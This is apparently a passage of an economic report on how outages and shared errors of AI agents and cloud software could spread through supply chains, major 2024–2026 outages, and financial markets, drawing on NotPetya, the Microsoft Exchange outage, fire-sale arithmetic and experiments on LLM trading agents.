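In a model fitted to these data, the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth in the following year by an estimated 0.47 percentage points. Without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimated reduction would have been 0.21 points. The firm-level results are stronger evidence because the national estimate also depends on how the model represents substitution.

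### The NotPetya attack

NotPetya is the closest of these precedents to an agent failure. Russian military intelligence released this malicious program in June 2017 through Ukrainian tax software, and it spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It halted operations around the world without warning, though it damaged no factories.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight public companies that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack disrupted directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It then compared 233 of these companies' customers with firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. The paper estimates the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times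 the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported.

The fourfold figure is imprecise. The estimated fall of 1.3 percentage points has a standard error of 0.6, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to nearly double the estimate. The fourfold figure also compares the customers' lost profits with the costs that the eight companies chose to report.

Customers with at least five suppliers in the disrupted supplier's industry did not lose profits, while those with one to four did. Many affected customers drew on cash and bank credit, which let them maintain investment and employment. They were also more likely to find new suppliers afterwards and drop the old ones.

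Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' customers or on the eight companies' suppliers. The effects of the Japanese earthquake spread further, perhaps because it destroyed buildings and equipment that took much longer to replace than computer systems. The NotPetya study also covered mostly large listed firms, which tend to have more cash than the small businesses in the Japanese data. A two-week agent outage would probably resemble NotPetya more than the earthquake, although carriers with only a few trucks might run out of cash.

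Maersk's volume fell by only 20% because employees handled the remaining 80% by hand while technicians reinstalled 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. A firm that has lost the staff who know the work could not do the same. Columbia University's school of international affairs uses Maersk as a teaching case on dividing up networks and preparing to recover data (Columbia SIPA, 2022).

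### What determines the size of the loss

The same outage can cost one firm almost nothing and ruin another. Its length matters, but so do the firm's stocks, its fallback, how much of the work can wait, and how long a return to normal takes. A simple formula combines them:

loss = v(1 − f)(1 − d)(T − s + R/2)

Here v is the value of a normal day's sales. The outage lasts T days, and stocks cover the first s of them. A fallback handles a share f of the work, and customers make a share d of the missed purchases later. Sales return steadily to normal over R days of recovery, so the firm loses on average half of each day's affected sales during that period. The formula applies only when T is greater than s.

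In an invented example, a supermarket chain sells $1 million of goods a day, and its ordering agent stops working for five days. Stocks last two days, employees can place 40% of orders by hand, customers make half of the missed purchases later, and recovery takes four days. The chain loses $1.5 million in sales. The table shows the loss when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Change | Loss |
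|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million |
| The outage lasts ten days | $3 million |
| The chain has no stocks | $2.1 million |
| Nobody can order by hand | $2.5 million |
| No missed sales return | $3 million |
| Sales recover at once | $0.9 million |

An outage of a day and a half would cost the chain almost nothing in sales. Its customers would never know about it.

Much office work can wait. A company can send invoices a few days late, and a coding agent can usually finish a feature later. But a firm can't answer customer calls in advance, and a refrigerated truck needs its instructions without delay.

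The evidence on deferred sales is mixed. After NotPetya, the skin-care company Beiersdorf reported that sales worth €35 million had moved from the second quarter to the third, whereas Barrot and Sauvagnat found no rebound on average. Recovery can take much longer than the original failure. Six weeks after NotPetya, FedEx's European subsidiary TNT was still using manual processes, and customers were still getting late deliveries and invoices.

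Stocks also limit how far a failure travels. Suppose a packaging plant stops for five days and every firm it supplies, directly or indirectly, holds three days of stock. A food maker runs out of packaging after three days and loses two days of production. The supermarket it supplies has enough food to cover those two days, so the failure ends there. If the packaging plant stops for 20 days instead, the food maker loses 17 days of production and the supermarket goes 14 days without that food to sell.

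This protection fails if the agents of all three firms stop at once, because input stocks protect a firm from its suppliers' failures but not from its own. The food maker has packaging but can't schedule its production line, and the supermarket has a full warehouse but can't dispatch the food to its stores. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that protective arrangements work only if they remain usable under the conditions that caused the failure. For example, a telephone service is a poor backup for online ordering if both depend on agents running on the same model.

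### Wrong output that nobody notices

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the agent has failed. Suppose instead that the supermarket's ordering agent misreads a product list and records a case of sauce as 12 jars when it holds 10. A store sells 120 jars a day, so the agent orders ten cases and the store receives only 100 jars. The store has 240 jars in stock, enough to cover two days without deliveries. With a daily shortage of 20 jars, that stock lasts 12 days and hides the mistake in the meantime.

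The error also misleads suppliers about demand. The sauce maker sees orders fall from 120 jars to 100, assumes that people want less sauce, and buys fewer tomatoes. When the store notices the empty shelf, it orders 360 jars, 120 for the day and 240 to rebuild its stock, but the sauce maker has just cut production. Operations researchers use the term "bullwhip effect" for swings in orders that grow as they move up a supply chain. If hundreds of stores use the same model, they may all place the larger order in the same week.

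Ordering errors can happen without AI. In 2001, Nike blamed ordinary planning software for about $100 million in lost sales after the new system ordered too many of some shoes and too few of others. The software's supplier disputed the blame.

Correcting the records can take more work than correcting the agent. Suppose the freight broker's agent gets 5% of its 300 daily bookings wrong and nobody notices for 20 days. This produces 300 wrong bookings, as many as the broker would miss in a one-day outage, but they are mixed in among 6,000. At five minutes each, checking all 6,000 would take 500 hours. A recent backup may not help, since it contains the same errors.

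Other software can also act on incorrect records. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes a hypothetical train whose badly calibrated vibration sensor leads an AI system to predict faults that don't exist. The railway then reschedules trains unnecessarily and causes delays elsewhere.

People start limiting the damage from a halt on the first day. Undetected errors do less damage per day but can continue for weeks, so whether they are worse than a halt depends mainly on how soon they reach someone who can recognise them. A bad booking comes to light within hours, when a truck arrives at the wrong door, but staff may never notice that a sales forecast is slightly wrong.

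### Research that includes AI

Recent studies of AI and supply networks mostly describe routes a failure could take, without measuring them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which examines AI's environmental risks, suggests that a failure could spread quickly through a food system that uses AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics. In one route it identifies, a model's biased output becomes the input of other models.

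*SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, finds it plausible that AI creates new connections between systems and makes failures spread faster. Failures in physical infrastructure often take hours to spread, giving operators time to respond, but connected AI systems may react to one another at machine speed. Defensive AI could itself become part of the chain of failures. Empirical evidence "remains sparse", however, according to the survey.

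An agent's speed matters less once the failure reaches physical goods. An agent can send a thousand wrong orders in a minute, but a store with two days of stock won't run out for two days. The orders may still go out before anyone can stop them, and the trucks may already be on the road when somebody notices.

Nobody appears to have published a production-network model with measured data on AI agents. The sales figures needed to apply Hulten's theorem would be the easiest data to obtain. It would be harder to find out which tasks in each sector stop without agents, how long firms can manage without them, and how much of the work employees could take back. National accounts don't record these last three things, and the oil and earthquake studies can't supply them.

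## What large outages have shown

The closest evidence on how an outage of AI agents would spread comes from large failures of ordinary software. In each, thousands of organisations that depended on one supplier's system lost it at the same time. The three largest recent cases can be used to test the claims about shared suppliers and spreading failures, but not those about delegated decisions or unpredictable behaviour, because AI did not cause any of them.

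### How Microsoft's email service failed

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, lost access to their mailboxes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, with problems in more than 70 countries. The fault was in a networking gateway, a large group of servers that receives users' connections and directs them to Microsoft's office services.

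The outage began with a defective fix that Microsoft started installing on its gateway servers in July. Under certain loads, tasks queued for one shared resource inside Windows until the server stopped responding. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, explained that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker ones. Microsoft had installed the fix gradually over several weeks, which is the standard way to catch a bad update, but a gradual release catches a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the release. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble before the outage.

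Those conditions came together in November. On the 11th, an unrelated problem took nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, which left each remaining server with about 16% more work. At 01:07 UTC on the 12th, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched from a second gateway to this one, which also carries Exchange Online. Such switches are a routine way to keep services running. Lamanna wrote that the gateway could have coped if the missing capacity had been the only problem. With the Teams traffic added, the load triggered the defect about 15 hours after the switch, when American use was at its peak.

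As servers stopped, Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to those still working. This protects customers when a few machines fail, but here it made each remaining server more likely to hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining 20%, each would have faced five times its normal load. Barriers between groups of servers should have kept the failure local. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, they failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe.

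The outage therefore involved both a common shock and contagion. Every server already had the defect, and the overload that triggered it passed from one server to the next, as in the earlier example of four providers with too little spare capacity. Without the redirected traffic, the defect might have stopped only a few servers.

Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again when engineers restarted them. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final report, lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the patch, restart it again and return it to use. Engineers did this to large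 groups of servers at once, in some cases more than half of a region. Teams and Microsoft's document services could move to another gateway and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not move.

Email servers normally retry a failed delivery for a limited time before giving up. During the Outlook outage, Microsoft extended that limit from 24 hours to 48, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no email was lost. The main disruption ended ten minutes before the first delayed messages would have reached the old limit, and a backlog of messages still had to be delivered.

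### What part AI played

Microsoft says that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage, and El Cronista reports that Microsoft's final report also rules out AI tools. Microsoft investigated itself and sells AI tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. An Australian minister repeated its explanation, but Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) notes that he was relaying the company's position, not an independent finding. Still, the published account is detailed and explains the failure without AI.

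The outage did disrupt AI services. Some features of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, stopped working because they read data from users' mailboxes. OpenAI recorded errors in the connector that links its products to Microsoft 365, and the mail, calendar and search tools in Anthropic's connector failed on many requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. An agent that answered customers' email was therefore of little use to a firm that had lost Exchange Online, even if the firm had a contract with a second model provider.

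Microsoft now plans to use more AI agents when such failures happen. It declared a "Code Red", its most urgent kind of repair programme, in internal memos reviewed by Reuters (*Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show*, The Korea Times, 2026). Engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats and struggled to keep track of their theories and decisions because the diagnostic data was scattered among separate systems. The agents are meant to help engineers examine that data faster. Microsoft wants to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. In another recent incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all its servers.

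Faster diagnosis would probably have shortened the outage. Microsoft took until 19:20 UTC, three hours after the disruption began, to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. It took another 12 hours to reverse the faulty change on part of the gateway. But diagnostic agents that depend on the service they are meant to repair may be unavailable when engineers need them. In November the engineers could still talk to one another because Teams chats worked for most of the outage. The one-hour target also creates a risk, because it leaves less than an hour to notice that a fix is faulty before it reaches every server.

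### How people worked without email

In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, general practices and community health services. IBTimes Australia reports that hospitals cancelled some operations, that some staff used paper records, and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, declared a "code grey", which signals an infrastructure failure.

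A trial in Manchester stopped for a time, and Australian courtrooms lost their video feeds. Some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, and police chiefs advised people with urgent concerns to telephone. American law enforcement agencies had difficulty processing bail payments.

In finance, the disruption mostly affected communication. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار* reports email problems at Euronext, which runs several European stock exchanges. Financial firms in Taiwan confirmed some trades by fax, and one institution cancelled a bond buyback. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that three Indian airlines could not receive or answer some passengers' emails. Maersk, which had gone back to manual work after NotPetya, told customers it was having communication problems.

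The Microsoft outage described in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) did not affect organisations that ran the company's email software on their own machines. Firms that run open-weight models themselves have the same protection.

Most of the organisations that lost email still had staff who knew how to do the work. The Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage*, relaying CNN reports, describes office workers who phoned colleagues or walked over to their desks. The Taiwanese firms could use a fax machine because somebody there knew what a trade confirmation had to contain. A firm that had long left this work to agents might have had nobody who knew how to do it.

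### Economic loss and insured loss

Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that the Microsoft outage cost about $7 billion worldwide. Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft podrían haber costado* reports that the firm started with 430 million users, assumed that most had suffered only inconvenience, and estimated that up to 26 million people on Thursday and 51 million on Friday had been interrupted badly enough to cause an economic loss. Together these make 77 million lost user-days, at an estimated cost of about $91 each.

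The result depends heavily on those 77 million user-days, which nobody measured. If the true number was half as large, the loss was about $3.5 billion. The estimate would also be too high if many people caught up on their work the following week. Patrick Anderson, who runs the firm, called the estimate a starting point and said that the full extent was unknown. Because it counts only lost working time, it also leaves out harms such as delayed cancer referrals.

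Insurers expected to pay much less. The credit-rating firm Morningstar DBRS made a preliminary estimate of $300 million to $500 million, about 4% to 7% of the estimated economic loss, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026). Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* reports that CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, estimated the insured loss at no more than $350 million and possibly less than $100 million, while Kovrr, a similar company, thought it could reach $700 million.

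The gap between the economic and the insured loss comes largely from the wording of insurance policies. Some cyber policies pay only for malicious attacks. Others have a waiting period, typically four hours for small companies and 12 hours or more for large ones, so a large company with a 12-hour wait bears the losses from the first half of a 24-hour outage itself. The law firm Bracewell explains in *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026) that insurers designed cyber policies for hackers and property policies for fire and wind, and that a software fault at an outside supplier fits neither well.

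A company also has to prove that it lost profits or had extra expenses. A shop that sells through promotional emails might show lost sales, whereas an accountant who spent a day without email may have lost time but no fees. CyberCube also attributed the low claims to many businesses quickly switching to other ways of communicating. That switching is evidence of resilience, but the exclusions and waiting periods are not, because they only determine who bears the loss.

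### The CrowdStrike and AWS failures

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. The update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024).

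Computers that could not finish starting up could not receive a correction over the internet, so people had to repair many machines by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of its Windows installations were working again. A gradual release would probably have stopped this update early because the fault appeared at once, but it did not stop Microsoft's faulty update, where the fault stayed hidden for months.

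Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, estimated that the update cost the Fortune 500 $5.4 billion. It put the worldwide cost at about $15 billion, with insurers covering 10% to 20%, according to TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions*.

The failure at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, on 20 October 2025 began with an empty address record. Programs use these records to find services on a network, and this one belonged to DynamoDB, a database service in AWS's oldest and busiest region. The automated system that managed the records did not repair it. Customers' programs could not connect to the database, and the fault spread to other AWS services. *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*, Ali's analysis for Moody's risk-modelling business, identified more than 570 affected service providers.

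AWS had a setback during its recovery, much as Microsoft did. AWS reported by 8:35 a.m. Eastern time that it had dealt with the address problem, but outages had risen sharply again by 1 p.m., and it did not report normal service until 6:53 p.m. The automation at fault was conventional software. The outage also affected AI companies, including the search service Perplexity.

Estimates of losses from the AWS outage differ widely. Ali's average estimate of insured losses in the United States was $22 million, with a 95% chance that they would not exceed $76 million. CyberCube estimated losses of up to $581 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *After AWS, Microsoft Faces Wide Azure Outage Before Earnings*. Part of the difference is that Ali's $22 million is an average for a single country, while CyberCube's figure is an upper limit.

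| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 | Microsoft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faulty update | Empty address record | Dormant defect triggered by overload |
| Reach | 8.5 million computers | Over 570 service providers | About 430 million users |
| Duration | 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair | About 15 hours | About 24 hours |
| Economic loss | About $15 billion | No comparable estimate | About $7 billion |
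| Insured loss | $1.5–3 billion | $22 million (US only) | Under $100 million to $700 million |
| Part played by AI | None | Some AI services stopped | Copilot features and AI connectors failed |

The number of people or machines an outage affects is a poor guide to its cost. By these estimates, the CrowdStrike update cost about $1,800 for each computer it crashed, and the Microsoft outage cost about $16 for each user. The two firms used different methods, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Many of CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, hospitals and shops that could not serve people without their computers, whereas most office workers can manage for a day without email.

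### When AI providers fail together

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had outages at nearly the same time. The AI services themselves failed, so this case resembles the feared failure more closely than the other three cases do. A firm that used agents from one of these providers and had a backup contract with another might have found both unavailable.

A data-centre failure, rather than unexpected model behaviour, caused the outage of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Users who left one service may have then overloaded the others, but this is conjecture. It is plausible if a large service failed first. If a tenth of its users try a rival that is a tenth of its size, the rival's load doubles. It is much less likely if the smaller service failed first, because even if all its users moved to the larger one, the larger service's load would rise by only 10%. Investigators would need the providers'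 traffic records to determine whether requests rose before each service failed or only afterwards.

The timing might also have been chance. If three services each independently had trouble on one day in five, all three would have trouble on the same day about three times a year, though far less often in the same hour. Large failures also coincide for unrelated reasons. AWS, Chase bank and United Airlines all had serious problems in the same month as Microsoft's outage, and IBTimes Australia reports separate explanations.

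Outages of AI services seem to have become more common. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted 6 days of disruption to AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. But Downdetector relies on user complaints. It received more than 7.4 million during the Microsoft outage, which Asharq Al-Awsat notes is not the number of people affected.

Complaints increase with the number of users as well as the number of faults. If a service has five times as many users as a year ago, the same fault produces about five times as many complaints, and a problem once too small to notice may now count as a disruption. The low starting figure also exaggerates the trend. Six more days of disruption in early 2025 would have cut the increase from 8.5-fold to 4.25-fold. Complaints also come from people, many of whom use chat windows, so a billing agent that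 stops at three in the morning may go unreported. Ookla's count is reasonable evidence that people encounter AI outages more often, but it doesn't measure how much less reliable the service has become for firms that run agents.

### What the losses imply for agents

The $7 billion loss from the Microsoft outage is less than 0.007% of annual world output, which is more than $100 trillion, and under 3% of the output of an average day. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that Anderson Economic Group estimated American losses from the Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights on 13 November at $6.1 billion. The group's estimate for the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada is $10.7 billion, adjusted for inflation, although the blackout affected only about 50 million people.

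These results favour the sceptics. A service with hundreds of millions of users failed around the world, but the consultancy estimated that only about one user in eight lost measurable output on the worse of the two days. People found other ways to communicate, and the delayed messages arrived. In all three large software outages, engineers restored most of the affected systems within about a week, and usually within a day.

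But the outages suggest that customers can't always rely on suppliers to contain their own failures. Microsoft had tested its fix, released it gradually, kept spare capacity and built barriers between groups of servers, yet most of the gateway still failed within two hours. Lamanna told a company review that the affected component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". If that refers to the 24-hour outage, the allowance is about two and a half hours a year. Customers could easily tolerate that much downtime if it were spread over interruptions of a few minutes each. But a supplier can also meet its average reliability target over ten years if all the downtime falls on one day and every customer loses the service at once.

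An outage of agents could cost more than an email outage of the same length, because it would stop the work itself as well as the messages about it. Even the longest of these disruptions was short compared with the supply chain examples, so the loss estimates don't cover what happens after inventories run out and small firms run short of cash.

Small outages may matter more in total than the famous ones. *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (Oxford Economics, 2026) puts the cost of downtime at $600 billion, drawing on a survey of 2,000 executives at large companies. Oxford Economics worked with Splunk, which sells software for detecting outages and benefits from a high figure. Even a tenth of the $600 billion would be more than twice the combined cost estimates for the CrowdStrike and Microsoft outages.

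Users also noticed all of these failures within minutes, because their email or computer had stopped working, and engineers began fixing them the same day. No outage of this size has shown what happens when a widely used system keeps running but gives thousands of firms the same wrong answer.

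## Financial markets and payments

If many firms got the same wrong answer from their agents, the damage would probably spread fastest in finance. A supermarket that places a wrong order can sell from its stock for a couple of days. An investor has no such buffer, because other people's sales change the value of her shares within seconds. If she bought the shares with borrowed money, a fall in their price can entitle the lender to demand repayment, often on the same day. Banks also have to make payments by fixed deadlines, usually relying on money that other banks owe them.

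### How a small fall in prices grows

In an invented example, a company publishes its accounts in a new format. Agents at several pension funds run on similar models, and they all mistake a one-off charge for a lasting loss. They sell within the same minute, and shares in the whole industry fall 2%.

For example, a group of hedge funds, which are investment funds that often borrow heavily, might own $100 billion of the same shares, bought with $20 billion of their own money and $80 billion of loans. Their lenders require the funds' own money to equal at least a fifth of the shares' value. If the shares fall 2%, to $98 billion, the funds' own money shrinks to $18 billion. That supports only $90 billion of shares, so the funds have to sell $8 billion. Those sales lower the price again, which forces more sales. Economists call this a fire sale, because the owners can't wait for a better price.

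The size of the final loss depends on how many buyers are ready.

| Price fall from each $10 billion of forced sales | Total fall, including the first 2% | Hedge funds' own money left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2% | $16.9 billion |
| 2% | 6.5% | $14.2 billion |
| 4% | 24% | $4.4 billion |

This can happen even if the hedge funds don't use AI. The agents' mistake caused only the first 2% of the price fall, and the loan terms caused the rest. But agents that would normally buy cheap shares may have misread the same accounts, which would leave fewer buyers and make each forced sale push the price down further. *Agentic Trading* (2026) adds that agents on similar models could trigger their stop-loss orders together, selling automatically once a price falls to a chosen level.

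The calculation leaves out investors who read the accounts correctly and buy. They might push the price back up within an hour, but the hedge funds would still have sold at the lowest price.

Forced selling of this kind happened in July 2026. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, describes an example from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated, heavily leveraged bets on AI companies and had to sell after its lenders demanded more collateral. The report doesn't attribute the sale to trading agents.

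### Payments that must arrive on time

Suppose three banks each owe the next one $100 million, in a circle, and each plans to pay with the money it receives. A fraud-screening agent at the first bank wrongly blocks its payment. The second bank then can't pay the third, and the third can't pay the first, even though the three debts cancel out. A $100 million loan to the second bank would let the other two payments go through, but that bank couldn't repay the loan until somebody overruled the agent.

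In November 1985, a fault in ordinary software stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to their buyers, while it still had to pay for incoming bonds. The bank borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the US Federal Reserve. The loan kept the problem from spreading, which is a reason to think that central banks could also contain a short failure of AI agents.

Manual fallbacks are weak for payments. Some Taiwanese firms confirmed trades by fax during the Microsoft outage, but a large bank can't process millions of payments that way. There is also much less evidence on agents in payments than on agents in trading, which researchers can at least simulate.

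### How AI could add to old weaknesses

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, matches features of AI with five known sources of financial crises. The Board is the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole.

| Source of crises | What it means | How AI could add to it |
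|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | Banks and funds owe money at short notice but own assets that take time to sell | Users who discover a flaw in a trusted model may all rush to sell or withdraw |
| Common exposures | One event harms many firms | Firms that use the same few models take similar positions |
| Interconnection | Firms owe money to one another or share suppliers | A few AI providers become hubs with links to most firms |
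| Lack of substitutes | Few suppliers offer a critical service | Firms can't quickly replace a failed provider |
| Leverage | Debt magnifies losses | Similar reactions to a shock make forced sales larger |

The difficulty of monitoring complex models adds to all five. If neither firms nor supervisors can tell what the models are doing, they can't see which positions are alike or which services have no replacement until a crisis exposes them.

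Research that Cecchetti and colleagues review suggests that people are slow to trust algorithms, then trust them too much, and abandon them after an error faster than they would a human adviser. Overreliance could therefore do damage both when investors build up similar positions on a model's advice and when they later all exit those positions at once.

The framework identifies ways a crisis could develop but doesn't estimate how likely or large each would be. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that a feature of AI linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. They also point out that uniformity existed before AI. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and four companies supply over half the market for financial risk-management systems. The added risk from uniformity depends on how much more alike AI makes decisions, which experiments have begun to test.

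### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, warned that generative AI could lead to herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Later that year, Hansen and Lee found that AI agents herded less than people did (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve staff paper, 2025).

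Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In one version, the agents followed their own signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another, where the market maker who sets the price doubts that traders know anything, the figures were 97% and 51%. Agents traded the same way regardless of their signals in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people.

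Some of this independence came from a reasoning mistake. In one round, the price had fallen to about 16 because others had sold. An agent with an unfavorable signal reasoned that the share still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30, and bought. If it had treated the price as evidence, it would have valued the share at about 7 and sold. Buying into a falling market would slow a fire sale that began with an error, but it loses money when the sellers are right.

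AI agents' low rate of herding may not last in commercial use, because trading firms will probably try to train them to follow the crowd when doing so is profitable. In the second version of Hansen and Lee's game, agents that were told when following the crowd would be profitable herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

Agents can all be wrong even when they don't herd. Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, and explained this in the instructions, but Claude 3.5 still traded the wrong way every time. The newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected.

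### Do they make the same trades?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left (the residuals). More capable models had more similar residuals. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs, a modest effect could easily go undetected. Averaging across a very large number of such traders would remove only about half of the variance in the residuals, whereas independent residuals would cancel out almost entirely.

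The second experiment simulated a market for one asset, with some traders acting at random and the others all run by a single model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). As model traders replaced random ones, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value, because the model traders agreed with one another and were right.

The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. This was an extreme test, because the commentary was unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value. A shared false story can turn good traders into harmful ones, but the test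 does not measure how often real news would do so.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarizes research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair was equally correlated, that implies a correlation of about 0.68 between any two.

The results differ mainly because the experiments measure different things. Hansen and Lee gave traders different private signals and counted how often the traders ignored those signals. Ross and colleagues gave every model the same information and measured how similarly the models reacted. An agent that never copies anyone will still sell at the same moment as hundreds of others if they all misread the same report in the same way. Funds that do their own research resemble the traders in the first experiment, while funds that react to public news resemble the models in the second.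 Neither experiment included lenders who demand repayment, so neither tests the fire sale.

Agents may also act on a shared belief faster than people, whose hesitation can spread selling over days. In a simulated market described in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents' trades matched their stated expectations more closely than people's usually do. Shared AI advice can also reach ordinary investors directly, without going through professionals. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group report on British adults, in which 37% of AI users used AI for investment research and recommendations.

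Tacit collusion, in which traders avoid competing without any agreement, is a separate problem. Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which trading algorithms learned to coordinate and earned more than they would have by competing. Those algorithms learned by trial and error and weren't language models. Collusion mostly harms other investors by giving them worse prices, so the simulations are weaker evidence of a potential crash than of a market that works badly every day.

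### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated selling caused a brief market collapse long before language models. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when an investment firm's program began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

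High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew, and the futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. Ross and colleagues note that the crash had erased nearly $1 trillion in market value at its worst point.

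The program followed its instructions exactly, and it harmed the market because its designers hadn't included price in those instructions. Prices recovered so quickly that lenders had little time to demand repayment. The crash is good evidence that automated sellers can sell faster than buyers can absorb, but it doesn't show a full fire sale. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far affected few institutions, and warn that AI could speed up reactions in other parts of the financial system.

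The existing market-wide halt had not triggered, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones share index. Regulators lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the broader S&P 500 index, and a fall of that size now stops trading for 15 minutes. They also introduced price bands for individual shares. Trades outside the band can't go through, and if a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

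Market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Halts can also cause problems, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 pauses made it hard to value funds that owned the affected shares. A pause would give people time to discover that agents had misread a set of accounts. But the agents may resume selling afterwards unless somebody corrects them, and the hedge funds still owe their lenders.

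### Accidents and attacks in the 2026 assessments

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has treated common behaviour ("market correlations") and cyberattacks ("cyber risks") as separate risks since at least 2024, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 it published draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The FSB warns that shared models and data could lead institutions to behave alike and amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

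The use of AI agents in finance is already widespread but often experimental. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were using agents, including 29% that were only running pilots.

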